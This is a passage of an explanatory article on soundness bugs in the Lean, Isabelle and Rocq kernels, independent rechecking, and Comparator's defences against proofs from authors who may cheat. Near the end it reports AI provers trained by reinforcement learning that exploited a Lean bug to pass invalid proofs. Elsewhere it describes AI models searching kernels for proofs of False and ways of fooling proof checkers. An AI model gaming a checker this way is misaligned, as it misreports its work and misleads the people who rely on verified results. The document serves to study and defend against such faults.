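A kernel compares the same expressions many times, so it stores earlier results. Lean's kernel used to group expressions it had found equal. If it had found `a` equal to `b` and `b` equal to `c`, it also treated `a` and `c` as equal.

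Equality is transitive, so the kernel was correct to infer from earlier comparisons that a equals c. But its comparison does not recognize every true equality, so comparing a with c directly could fail. The answer therefore depended on which comparisons the kernel had already made. None of the answers was false, but other parts of the kernel relied on getting the same answer each time. A specially built input used the discrepancy to make the kernel generate a recursor whose type did not fit its computation rule, which allowed a proof of False. Lean now stores the result for each pair separately, so earlier comparisons of other expressions no longer affect it.

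### Circular definitions in Isabelle

Isabelle keeps inductive types out of its kernel, but it must still let users define new constants and types. A bad definition can do as much harm as a false axiom. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019), a history of the system, notes that an early version of Mike Gordon's HOL accepted definitions that made the logic inconsistent.

Overloading has caused soundness bugs in Isabelle. It allows a constant to have separate definitions for different types, so zero can mean one thing for integers and another for matrices. Isabelle must check that these definitions are not circular. In 2006, Obua found that it accepted some overloaded definitions that introduced inconsistencies. Several years later, Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu discovered that Isabelle could still fail to detect a circular definition if the circle passed through the definition of a type.

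Popescu later posted Kunčar's example to an Isabelle mailing list. It needs only a truth value c and a type T:

1. T has one element for each member of the set {True, c}.
2. c is False if T has exactly one element, and True otherwise.

If c is True, the set is {True}, so T has one element and c is False. If c is False, the set has two members, so T has two elements and c is True. Both cases lead to a contradiction. Each definition looks acceptable by itself, and the circularity is visible only when you read them together, because T depends on c and c depends on T.

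TU Munich's *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL* offers a patch for the 2014 version of Isabelle and a file that proves False without the patch but fails once it is applied. Popescu reported that the 2016 version rejects the example. In their 2019 journal article of the same title, Kunčar and Popescu acknowledge that overloaded definitions have "a history of inconsistent behavior". They proved that with their stronger checks, overloaded constants and type definitions cannot make Isabelle's basic logic inconsistent.

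Their proof was on paper. *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* (2020) later checked the argument by machine and corrected it in a few places. *A Verified Cyclicity Checker* (2022) then presented a verified program that looks for circular definitions. The fault in this episode was in Isabelle's code for admitting definitions, not in its small set of inference rules, so a count of the lines in a trusted kernel should include that code.

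### Stérin's experiment with Claude

VulnCheck credits Tristan Stérin with finding the two termination bugs that Rocq 9.2.0 fixed. In March 2026, Stérin used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to test several kernels. The experiment produced seven proofs of False in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean (a Lean kernel written in Lean), and none in Lean's official kernel.

Stérin cautioned that the expert hints for Rocq were more precise, which makes the count of seven against none weaker evidence in Lean's favor. A model that knows which part of a kernel has caused trouble before has far less to search. Claude also missed a Lean bug that became famous soon afterwards, in July. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026) lists every Lean 4 version before 4.32.2 as affected, so the flaw was already there when Claude searched.

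### The disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture in almost a century.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a disproof in Lean that he had produced with the help of AI. It contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the fault as issue 14576. According to de Moura's postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers had a fix ready an hour after the report. Joachim Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements, and the developers released it in version 4.32.2 the same day.

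The bug concerned nested inductive types, in which the type being defined appears inside another type. For example, a tree can be defined as a node with a list of smaller trees. Lean's kernel replaces "list of trees" with an auxiliary type that it generates. The containing type may have a phantom parameter, which none of its constructors use, such as a label on a list that has no effect on the list's contents. When the kernel generated the auxiliary type, it dropped the argument for such a parameter without ever checking that the argument was well typed. An ill-typed expression in that position could lead to a proof of False.

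Ordinary Lean source code could not trigger the bug, because the part of Lean that processes source text checks these arguments itself. The proof had to use metaprogramming, which lets a Lean file run code that sends a declaration straight to the kernel. This requirement gave little protection to readers of other people's proofs. According to Lean's notes for version 4.32.2, the bug could make even Comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted authors, accept an invalid proof. De Moura considered the bug an error in the implementation rather than in the logic.

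Kumar's proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, because of a different bug. Nanoda did inspect the argument that the official kernel skipped, but it did not fully check projections, which are expressions that take one field out of a structure. A projection names the structure it expects, and nanoda did not verify that name, so it wrongly accepted the expression hidden from the official kernel. Jeremy Chen had already reported this bug, and nanoda's developer had fixed it a week before Gopinathan filed his report, so an up-to-date version would have rejected the proof. Lean4lean shared the official kernel's bug because its treatment of inductive types is a port of the official code.

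A proof that combines two unrelated bugs invites suspicion. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find such bugs had only just become available.

A security advisory that circulated a few days later, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026), credits Gopinathan with the discovery, but according to Lean's notes, Kumar discovered the bug and Gopinathan reported it. The advisory also states that no stable release contained the fix, although version 4.32.2, which did, had been available for five days when the advisory appeared. Brossard also took nanoda's acceptance of the proof to mean that independent rechecking was not enough against this flaw. The postmortem shows that the proof needed a separate bug in each kernel, so the episode is weaker evidence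 against a second checker than he suggested.

### What Lean changed afterwards

Another soundness bug came to light in the week before the Collatz case. Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.32.1 credit Patrick Hulin with finding it with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel did not reject free variables (variables that nothing introduces) in the values of opaque definitions, which it never unfolds (issue 14484). Only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit this, and such a program already had easier ways to make Lean accept a bad proof.

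The two discoveries prompted a wider review. Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list twelve kernel changes, including the fixes for both issues, and give the developers' assessment of each.

| Change in Lean 4.33.0 | Developers' assessment | Could the fault fool Comparator? |
|---|---|---|
| Check arguments to phantom parameters (issue 14576) | Soundness bug | Yes |
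| Recognize universe levels that may turn out to mean "proposition" | Soundness bug | Yes |
| Reject free variables in opaque values (issue 14484) | Soundness bug | No |
| Reject names that clash with those the kernel generates for nested types | Soundness bug | No |
| Correct a fault in the module system | Soundness issue | No |
| Check for free variables in more places | Possible soundness issue | No |
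| Six other changes | Hardening, or no known soundness bug | Not applicable |

Lean's release notes for version 4.34.0 (2026) list three more ways to prove False, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported using the company's internal models. Two are the grouping of equal expressions and the overflowing reference counter. The third arose because Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal, so it must stop users from extracting data from a proof. Otherwise someone could take two proofs that a number exists, one built from 0 and one from 1, extract the numbers and conclude that 0 = 1.

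To enforce this rule, the kernel must determine whether an expression is a proposition, which it did by simplifying the expression's type. When the simplification got stuck, the kernel treated the expression as not being a proposition instead of rejecting it, and so failed to apply the rule. Nanoda accepted the same bad step and the resulting false proof, which makes this case more worrying for independent checking than Collatz.

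Lean's developers have since added checks that would catch whole classes of errors. The kernel used to accept the recursors it generated for new inductive types without checking them. It now checks the type of each recursor and confirms that its computation rules return results of the right type. Such checks add little overhead and can stop an exploit even when the underlying bug is still unknown.

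### What the number of bugs shows

Counts of known soundness bugs are a poor way to rank proof assistants because they reflect how hard people have looked. Gaëtan Gilbert found or helped to find thirteen of the 55 bugs on Coq's list. If he had worked on something else, the list might well be shorter and the kernel no safer. Stérin's experiment found no proofs of False in Lean's official kernel, but by mid-September the kernel had received at least eight soundness fixes, mostly because people and models had searched it more thoroughly.

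Projects also differ in what they publish about bugs and how they react to it. In the mailing-list discussion of Kunčar and Popescu's work, Makarius, who develops Isabelle, observed that Coq users routinely discuss genuine logical failures "without much excitement about it", and said that open discussion of problems in his own community still needed more effort. Coq's list includes faults that remain unfixed. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking* describes one in the command that reports what a theorem depends on. A library can prove False with universe checking switched off, then pass the result through a module in a way that keeps the problem out of the report, though coqchk rejects the file. A project that published no such list would look better in a comparison, but its users would be worse off.

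The number of soundness bugs found in a kernel also depends on how many people use it. Lean's developers (2026) counted more than 250,000 installations and 9,000 dependent repositories in June. Users are more likely to run into accidental bugs in a popular system, and researchers and AI companies have more reason to attack it. A system with few users may have a clean record only because nobody has tried to break it.

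Few soundness bugs are known to have invalidated a proof written in good faith. No entry on Coq's list reports a published theorem that had to be withdrawn. The closest case is a bug that Enrico Tassi found when he ran coqchk on Mathematical Components, a large library of mathematics. Coq had not been saving certain universe restrictions in its compiled files. The developers thought someone could exploit the bug by mistake, but the entry mentions no false theorem in the library.

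Soundness bugs can stay hidden for a long time. From version 8.5 to 8.16.0, Coq's native compiler looked at the wrong parts when it compared two function types. The developers rated the risk as "systematic". The bug lasted that long either because honest proofs rarely depended on the faulty comparison or because nobody noticed when they did.

Honest authors are also protected because they normally have reasons to believe a theorem before they formalize it, so a bug would mislead them only if it helped them prove something false that they already believed. An AI system that searches until the kernel accepts something lacks this protection. It can try malformed declarations that no mathematician would think of writing, and a soundness bug may be its shortest route to an accepted proof. Brossard quotes de Moura as saying of the Collatz case that "this is going to keep happening."

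## Independent checkers and checkers that are themselves proved

Someone who doubts Lean's kernel can recheck a proof with a program that other people wrote, or look for a proof that the kernel itself is correct. Mario Carneiro works on both in *Lean4Lean*. His reasons for writing lean4lean come from Lean's history. Nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel during the life of Lean 3. For Lean 4, the developers added fast arithmetic, nested inductive types and built-in projections to make the kernel faster, and soundness bugs came with them. The redesign also left Lean without external checkers, because the old ones did not work with Lean 4.

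Carneiro concludes that good intentions are not enough and that a project needs a process for catching mistakes. He names testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification. He expects the least from testing, because soundness bugs usually lie in cases the developer never thought of.

### Exporting a proof and checking it again

A second checker needs the proof in a form that does not depend on Lean's own code. The tool lean4export writes a text file containing the theorem, its proof term, and every definition and earlier theorem they rely on. Each part of each expression gets a numbered entry. For example, f(x) has one entry for f, one for x, and one for the application, which refers to f and x by their numbers.

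In *Lean Kernel Arena*, Breitner (2026) discussed this format with people who write or want to write checkers. One participant, James Hanson, pointed out that the exported proof of n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1 is 572 lines long, including the definitions it needs.

The second checker goes through the file and checks each declaration as Lean's kernel would. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing such programs, a checker also needs a parser to read the file and a printer to display its contents. Without a printer, users would know that the file is correct but not which theorem it proves. The guide describes writing a checker as more than an afternoon's work but feasible for a determined amateur.

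An exported file contains only data, so the checker never runs code from the proof's author. A hostile program therefore cannot interfere with the kernel from inside the same process. The Lean Language Reference warns that exporting does not protect against other kernel bugs, and that guarding against them requires an external checker such as nanoda.

Another proof assistant can also do the checking. *Alpha Announcement* introduced a tool that translates Lean exports into Coq's language and passes them to Coq's kernel. One run processed 10,245 entries containing 562,009 expression nodes. The import finishes even if an entry fails, to help with debugging, so a completed run does not mean that Coq accepted every entry.

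### The Lean Kernel Arena

In January 2026, Breitner announced the Lean Kernel Arena, a public website that runs Lean checkers on a shared set of exported files. It had five checkers by late February. A copy of the site from 28 November lists 36, including programs written in COBOL, Fortran, TeX and assembly language. Some are variants of one another, such as the current official kernel and its nightly build.

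The test set contains 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid proofs and 30 corner cases that a checker may either accept or reject. A checker can decline a test that uses a feature it does not support, and the arena also counts crashes and timeouts as declined. The arena ranks checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid proofs they reject, then by speed on Mathlib, and last by how many tests they decline.

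| Checker | Language | Invalid proofs rejected (of 97) | Valid proofs accepted (of 150) | Computing time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, version 4.35.0 | C++ | 97 | 150 | 33.7 minutes |
| nanoda | Rust | 97 | 148, with 2 declined | 16.0 minutes |
| lean4lean | Lean | 97 | 143, with 7 wrongly rejected | 40.3 minutes |

Nanoda's two declined tests are tiny files that number their entries in an unusual way. Lean4lean's seven wrong rejections are more of a nuisance, since they include a 1.5-gigabyte test called "navier-stokes-euler", but a wrong rejection cannot make anyone believe a false theorem. Nanoda accepted none of the 97 invalid proofs, though a few may have failed for the wrong reason, because the arena's setup does not distinguish Nanoda's rejections from other kinds of failure, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*.

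Eleven of the 36 entries handle every valid and invalid test correctly, so they avoid the mistakes that people have thought to test for. Nine entries accept at least one invalid proof. One of them, vow-lean-kernel, accepts two, although Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes it as "sound-by-construction" on whatever it accepts.

The arena needs corner cases partly because no checker can recognize every equality in Lean's theory. *Don't trust, verify* (Broekhoff, 2025) explains Carneiro's argument for this. For any program M, one can construct a Lean expression that unfolds one step further for each step M runs. Under a suitable (false) assumption, the expression equals a fixed value exactly when M halts. Turing showed that no algorithm can decide whether every M halts, so no algorithm can decide every equality in Lean. Two correct checkers may therefore give up at different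 points.

Breitner also found little to use as a specification except the official kernel's behaviour. At first, nanoda accepted "theorems" whose statements were not propositions. Nobody could prove False this way, but Breitner counted it as an error because the official kernel rejected such declarations. Nanoda's developer, Chris Bailey, added the check the same evening. If every developer treats the official kernel as the standard, they may also copy its mistakes.

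### The chance that two checkers are both wrong

Suppose two checkers each accept a given false proof with probability p. If their errors are independent, both accept it with probability p². When p is one in a thousand, requiring both checkers to accept the proof lowers the chance of error to one in a million.

Two checkers' errors can be correlated even if their developers never see each other's code, because some proofs are harder to check than others. Suppose one false proof in a hundred involves a subtle part of the logic, and each checker independently accepts such a proof with probability 1/10 but always rejects other false proofs. Each checker then accepts a false proof with probability 1/100 × 1/10, or one in a thousand. Both accept it with probability 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in ten thousand. That is a hundred times the one-in-a-million rate we would expect if their errors were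 uncorrelated.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers who had worked separately had made mistakes on the same difficult cases.

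In the arena's results, too, checkers tend to fail on the same proofs. Nanoclo, written in Rust, accepts two of the 97 invalid proofs, and lazylean, written in C++, accepts three. If their errors were independent, the expected number of invalid proofs that both accept would be 97 × 2/97 × 3/97, or about 0.06. In fact, lazylean accepts both of the invalid proofs that nanoclo accepts. Six entries wrongly accept a test that concerns recursors for nested types, although these include two pairs of variants. The arena's tests are deliberately difficult, so these figures don't measure error rates on ordinary proofs.

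Checkers that share code can also share faults. An earlier entry in the Lean Kernel Arena, described in *Checker "sonanoda"*, was an experimental modification of nanoda, so it probably inherited most of nanoda's faults. Lean4lean closely follows the official C++ kernel, performing the same operations in the same order. Carneiro reports that most of the bugs and oddities he discovered in lean4lean were also in the C++ code. This makes lean4lean less useful as an independent check, but it also means a correctness proof for lean4lean would be good evidence about the official kernel.

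Probabilities like p² describe accidental failures. Someone who wants a false proof accepted can search for a file that both checkers accept, and if one exists, its rarity only makes the search longer. An attacker can't just put one exploit for each checker into the same file, because each checker would reject the exploit meant for the other. The attacker needs bugs that one proof can exploit together, like the two unrelated bugs in the Collatz proof. Each additional checker requires another compatible bug. AI systems may make this search much easier. According to Lean's release notes, an OpenAI agent produced two distinct exploits from a single fault in Lean's kernel.

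In March 2026, de Moura claimed that some independent kernel had caught every bug. The faults that became known that summer cast doubt on the claim.

| Fault in the official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked argument in nested types (Collatz) | Rejected the proof, but a version one week older accepted it | Had the same fault |
| Failure to recognize a proposition | Accepted the false proof | Unaffected, the developers believe |
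| Grouping of equal expressions | Rejected both exploits | Not reported |
| Overflowing reference counter | Unaffected | Uses the same Lean runtime |

At least one of the two seems to have resisted each fault, so the claim may still be true. But neither resisted all of them, and in the Collatz case the result depended on whether nanoda was up to date. A reader who runs only one external checker therefore gets less protection than the claim suggests, and the case for running several up-to-date checkers is stronger.

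### What Gödel's theorem rules out

An alternative to using more checkers is to prove that a single checker is correct. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits what such a proof can show, because a consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a computer can list its axioms.

The statements a kernel accepts are, in effect, the theorems of its logic, so Lean's kernel never accepts a proof of False exactly when its logic is consistent. If someone proved in Lean that the logic is consistent, using only Lean's own axioms, Gödel's theorem would imply that Lean is inconsistent.

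The claim that a kernel is sound combines two separate claims:

1. The rules of the logic do not lead to a contradiction.
2. The program accepts a proof only if the rules allow it.

Gödel's theorem prevents Lean from proving that its rules are consistent, but it does not prevent Lean from proving that the program follows those rules. The second proof would not imply consistency, because a program could faithfully follow contradictory rules and would then correctly accept a proof of False. Nearly all the bugs in Lean's kernel described so far were errors in the program, which are the kind such a proof would exclude.

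Proving that the rules are consistent requires a stronger theory. In his 2019 thesis, which Broekhoff summarizes, Carneiro proved that Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory remains consistent when one adds any finite number of inaccessible cardinals. These are infinities so large that standard set theory can't prove they exist. A much weaker assumption would not be enough, because for any given number of inaccessible cardinals, Lean can construct a model of set theory that contains that many. The thesis covered an earlier version of Lean, and its proof does not directly apply to Lean 4, whose nested types and new rule for comparing structures change the theory.

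### Four attempts to prove a checker correct

In 2006, John Harrison made an early attempt to verify his own system, HOL Light. He wrote a detailed model of its kernel inside HOL Light and proved that the rules derive only true statements, with truth defined by a model in set theory. He got around Gödel's theorem in two ways. With HOL Light's usual axioms, he proved the soundness of a weaker logic that lacks the axiom of infinity (that an infinite set exists). He then added an axiom that a larger universe of sets exists and used it to prove the soundness of the full logic.

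Harrison's model left out the mechanisms for defining new constants and types, and circular definitions later caused trouble in that part of Isabelle. The model only described the OCaml code, so readers had to trust that the two matched and that OCaml's compiler translated the code correctly.

Candle, which Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen, Ramana Kumar and Thomas Sewell presented in 2022, closes these gaps. It reimplements HOL Light, including definitions, and runs on CakeML, a compiler with its own correctness proof. Its main theorem, which covers the machine code, is that every theorem the running program outputs is valid in higher-order logic, the logic of HOL Light. Kumar later published the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

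The Candle team proved this theorem in HOL4, so the proof depends on HOL4's kernel. The theorem also assumes that a sufficiently rich universe of sets exists and that the processor matches its mathematical model. Candle is the most complete of the four projects, but it only helps people who work in HOL Light's logic. It can't check a Lean or Rocq proof directly, and HOL Light users may have to adapt some of their scripts.

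MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, deals with the much richer logic of Rocq. Its developers wrote down Rocq's typing rules in Rocq, programmed a checker for them and proved the checker sound and complete, meaning it accepts exactly what the rules allow. They assume that every well-typed expression stops simplifying after finitely many steps. This assumption implies that the logic is consistent, so by Gödel's theorem they can't prove the assumption in Rocq. They describe the result as replacing trusted code with a trusted theory.

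The published proof for MetaRocq's checker leaves out Rocq's module system and some of its rules for universes and for comparing functions. It also takes the guard condition for recursive functions as given. These omissions matter because several bugs on Rocq's own list were in the guard condition and the module system. Even so, Carneiro notes that the work uncovered a bug in how Rocq treats unused variables.

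Lean4lean's correctness proof is the least finished, though the program can already check all of Mathlib. Carneiro has defined Lean's typing rules formally and proved basic facts about them. For example, a well-typed expression stays well typed when a variable in it is replaced with an expression of the same type. He has also verified some representative functions of the checker, and this work exposed one soundness bug, which has since been fixed.

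Other facts that the full proof needs are still conjectures. The most important is unique typing, which says that if an expression has two types, the rules make those types equal. Carneiro's 2019 thesis presented this as a theorem, but he later found an error in the proof. The proof sorted typing derivations into levels and needed substitution to combine derivations at levels i and j into one at the higher of the two levels, but the result can be at level i + j. The consistency result still holds because there are ways to prove it without unique typing. The error is a good reason to formalize the theory of a proof assistant, since it occurred in a pen-and-paper proof about the rules that a kernel is supposed to implement.

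Lean4lean also can't assume, as MetaRocq does, that simplifying a well-typed expression always ends, because in Lean's theory it sometimes doesn't. Carneiro therefore gives the checker a limited amount of "fuel". Each nested call to one of its four central functions uses one unit, and if the fuel runs out, the checker reports an error instead of accepting the proof. A limit of 1,000 units is enough to check all of Mathlib.

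Carneiro wrote lean4lean's correctness proofs in Lean, so a soundness bug in Lean could in principle make them worthless. The risk is small if nobody set out to exploit such a bug, and nanoda or another kernel can recheck the proofs.

### Translating inductive types before checking them

Carneiro calls inductive types the largest remaining gap in lean4lean's theory. The program accepts them, but he has not yet worked out exactly which new equations a valid inductive declaration may add to the logic. A simpler logic with only a few fixed inductive types would be much easier to verify.

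Carneiro's thesis showed that such a reduction is possible on paper by expressing Lean's inductive types, as they were in 2019, in terms of W-types and a few other types. A W-type is a type of trees in which every node has a label that determines the node's branches. The natural numbers need two labels, "zero" with no branches and "successor" with one. The number 2 is a successor node whose branch leads to another successor node, whose branch leads to a zero node. For lists of numbers, the label "empty" has no branches, and each possible first element has its own label with one branch for the rest of the list.

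Lean's kernel already does some translation of its own. *The Secret Life of Inductive Types* explains that the kernel temporarily turns a nested type into a group of types that refer to one another. The Collatz proof exploited a mistake in this step. Two years earlier, Breitner (2024) had proposed in *kernel extension* that most of the handling of nested types be moved out of the kernel.

A checker that translates inductive types into a simpler theory can check the result like any other definition, so a mistake in the translator should cause an error instead of a false theorem, as in Isabelle and HOL Light. However, some equations that Lean's kernel obtains by computation need a separate proof in the simpler theory. The translation must also preserve the meaning of each theorem, or the checker might accept a different theorem from the one in the file.

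Breitner has since written lean-inductive-models, a checker that takes this approach to inductive types. According to Lean's notes, it caught both exploits that OpenAI's agent built from the grouping of equal expressions. In the arena's November results, where it appears as ind-models, it rejects all 97 invalid proofs and accepts all 150 valid ones. It takes 36.0 minutes of computing time to check Mathlib, about 7 per cent more than the official kernel.

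## Checking proofs from an author who may cheat

A checker that reads an exported file can check whether the proofs in it are valid, but not whether they include the theorem the reader wanted or what the author's code did on the computer that produced the file. This rarely matters when the author is honest. Lean's reference manual gives separate advice for honest and malicious authors, and puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the malicious group. An AI system can belong in that group without a motive to cheat, since training can teach it to reuse a fault in the checker that it found by accident.

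### Why a successful build is weak evidence

When Lean builds a file, the elaborator (the large untrusted part of Lean) turns the text into statements and proof terms. The kernel checks the terms, and Lean stores the results in a compiled file. Authors can extend the elaborator with their own notation, tactics and commands, and Lean runs that code during the build. The code can also read and write files on the user's disk. The build's success message therefore comes from a program that the author could alter while it was running. If a kernel rechecks the finished proof in a separate process, none of the author's code runs there.

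A build can mislead in four general ways:

- The statement has an altered meaning. It looks right on the screen, but the file has changed what one of its symbols stands for.
- The theorem depends on a hidden axiom, perhaps in a file that it imports.
- The kernel never checks the proof, although Lean reports no error.
- The author's code has tampered with the environment, which is Lean's table of accepted definitions and theorems, or with Lean itself.

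*A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example in which a theorem's meaning has been altered. The theorem is plainly false as displayed, but it passed the build, the axiom report and a second run through the kernel.

Lean's manual recommends stronger checks as the risk of deception grows.

| Check | What it adds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | The kernel has accepted a proof of this theorem | An earlier theorem that it relies on may be unfinished |
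| List of axioms | Reveals unfinished proofs and extra axioms among everything the theorem uses | The author's code may have bypassed the kernel |
| lean4checker | Replays the stored proofs through the kernel | The author's code may have changed the statement's meaning or compromised the computer |
| Comparator | Compares the theorem with a statement the reader trusts | One of Comparator's own assumptions may fail |

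lean4checker rechecks whatever the compiled file contains. Mario Carneiro remarked in Rute's discussion that this proves little by itself, since the file "could just be empty". A checker for untrusted proofs must be given the expected theorem in advance.

### How Comparator works

Henrik Böving wrote Comparator at the organization that develops Lean, initially to judge AI systems in a series of mathematics competitions. The reader supplies a challenge file, which states the theorem and leaves its proof as `sorry`. The author supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. A short configuration file names the theorems to check and the axioms to allow, normally Lean's three standard ones. According to the tool's documentation on Reservoir, it then works as follows:

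1. Comparator builds the challenge inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can do to the computer, and exports the result as text.
2. It builds the solution in a sandbox too. The author's code runs at this point. It can read the computer's files, but with minor exceptions it can write only to the project's build directory.
3. In another sandboxed process, lean4export converts the compiled solution into text.
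4. Comparator checks that the theorem has the same statement in both exports, along with every definition that the statement uses, directly or indirectly.
5. It checks that the proof depends only on the permitted axioms.
6. It replays the solution through Lean's kernel. The reader can have nanoda check it as well.

The export step is necessary because a compiled Lean file contains memory addresses that Lean follows without checking. A malformed file might take control of the program that loads it. If that program also decided whether to accept the proof, the attacker could make it print "accepted". Comparator's main process reads only the exported text, which cannot execute code.

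Comparator checks the solution's statement against the challenge's to catch altered meanings. If a theorem mentions prime numbers, the solution's definition of a prime must match the challenge's, and so must the definitions it depends on. The expressions must be identical, so Comparator rejects even a harmless rewording. In *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025), Böving put Comparator's core at 176 lines, excluding the safeguards around it.

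When the check succeeds, Comparator guarantees that each named theorem has the same statement as in the challenge, that it uses no axioms beyond the permitted ones, and that Lean's kernel accepts its proof. The guarantee has six assumptions:

1. The reader controls or trusts the challenge file, everything it imports and the project's build settings.
2. Nobody has previously compiled the solution or another hostile file there, since its code could have rewritten the challenge.
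3. Comparator can find working copies of the sandbox program and the export tool.
4. The sandbox works, and the solution cannot escape from it.
5. Lean's kernel is correct or, if the reader also uses nanoda, at least one of the two kernels is.
6. The reader does not run the check from an account with administrator powers.

The sandbox relies on the operating system and the hardware. Comparator's recommended command includes a setting that blocks a known weakness in the sandbox program. Readers who obtain a complete compiled copy of the project by another safe route can avoid trusting the sandbox, because Comparator then does not need to rebuild the solution. The assumption about kernels failed in the Collatz case, and sandboxing would not have helped.

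Some challenges ask for an answer as well as a proof. For example, a solver asked to find a number greater than 37 can define the number as 38 and prove that 38 is greater than 37. But a solver asked whether a conjecture is true or false could give the conjecture itself as the answer, then prove the trivial claim that the conjecture is true exactly when it is true. Comparator would accept this, so its documentation requires that such answers also be checked separately, possibly by a person.

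### Whether the assumptions hold in practice

In *Does anyone use Comparator?*, Rute (2025) asked other Lean users about their experience with the tool. Boris Alexeev, who had worked on many Erdős problems with AI, had not used it. He checked proofs by hand or with his own script, which he called "definitely easily exploitable". Comparator's rule against compiling the solution beforehand bothered him because he often spends a long time building parts of a solution before it is finished.

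Rute agreed that several of the assumptions were probably unrealistic. He still advised people to write a challenge file afterwards and run Comparator, since it would remain the best checker available. The rule guards against code that alters files on the disk, and he thought such attacks were beyond the AI systems of the time. That view now looks too optimistic, because within nine months OpenAI's internal models were finding ways to make Lean's kernel prove False.

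Another user suggested checking a fresh copy of the project. This works if the challenge comes from a place that the solution's code could never write to, such as a public repository, and if the machine has never run that code. The author can then compile as often as necessary on a different machine. The assumption therefore mostly burdens people who want to check their own AI's work on the computer where the AI did it.

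A trusted challenge is harder to obtain. Rute expected many challenges to contain mistakes, and many proofs arrive without a challenge. Böving warned against generating the challenge automatically from an AI's files, because everything else depends on the challenge. Rute suggested instead writing the statement again independently and using the AI's theorem to prove it. That proof should fail if the two statements differ in substance, but a statement that was wrong from the start would still pass.

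Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalization uses Comparator to verify every solution, but Seed-Prover's developers did not use Comparator for the AI system's published results. Thomas Zhu, one of the developers, described a "crude check" for errors, missing proofs and extra axioms, followed by a comparison with the original statement for final submissions.

*SafeVerify*, an earlier tool by the pseudonymous developer GasStationManager, also compares a target file with a submission, allows only the three standard axioms and replays the proofs through the kernel. However, it leaves the build to the user and loads the compiled files directly, so a hostile build can cause damage before the check begins. By default it doesn't recheck imported files, and Carneiro noticed that an author who controls one could put anything in it. GasStationManager agreed and explained that his website accepts only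 single files, which it adds to a fixed Lean installation. SafeVerify is reasonable in that setting, and PutnamBench, a benchmark of university competition problems, has used it to verify some entries on its leaderboard.

### Proofs that rely on compiled code

When a proof is mainly a calculation, Lean's `decide` tactic can have the kernel do the calculation using the logical definitions. `native_decide` is faster because it runs compiled code instead and records the answer as an axiom.

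Anyone who accepts that axiom has to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, along with annotations in Lean's libraries that make the compiler replace a definition with faster code. Nothing proves that the faster code gives the same results. Niels Voss, a participant in Rute's May 2025 discussion, counted hundreds of these annotations and thought it very unlikely that all were correct.

Trail of Bits' absurd proof of Fermat's Last Theorem exploited one such mismatch, in the operation that extracts part of a text. The company's engineers found the fault in September 2026 while testing a code-review method with GPT-5.6. According to Trail of Bits, the fault affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and the editor showed the usual check marks beside the proof.

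Comparator's standard settings would have rejected this proof because of its fourth axiom. But a reader searching for a particular name might miss that axiom. Lean's manual calls the axiom for compiled code `Lean.trustCompiler`, but the report for the Fermat proof listed one with a longer name, specific to that theorem. Rejecting every axiom except the three standard ones is safer than searching for a name.

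This rule also excludes some useful proofs. Lean's `bv_decide` tactic, which proves facts about fixed-width binary numbers, uses compiled code internally. According to the manual, such vetted uses are generally trustworthy, but lean4checker and Comparator cannot confirm the compiled calculations because these tools have no access to the compiler.

### Provers that learned to exploit their checker

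Developers often train AI provers by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many proofs, a program checks them, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that passed. If the program accepts an invalid proof, training rewards it just as it would a valid one.

The best-known case involves DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that could let a tactic leave a proof unfinished without the usual warning. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) identifies at least three of the model's claimed proofs that depended on this bug. The bug was in Lean's front end, so a kernel check of the expected theorem would have exposed these proofs.

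In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) measured the problem in the smaller, seven-billion-parameter version of the model. They gave it 659 PutnamBench problems and used Lean to list the axioms used in each proof that compiled. They also tried a tree search, which proposes intermediate steps and makes more attempts at the promising ones.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems apparently solved | Solved after the audit | Share removed |
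|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

Making four times as many independent attempts raised the apparent score by five problems and the real score by one. These counts come from a single run of each setting, and Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the extra invalid proofs to the search method. They found no invalid proofs from two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover, or on three other sets of problems, so the behavior seems specific to one model on one kind of problem. It is unclear how much the bug distorted the model's training. In the discussion started by Rute, Chris Bailey found it interesting that the model hadn't learned to use this "guaranteed winning move" everywhere.

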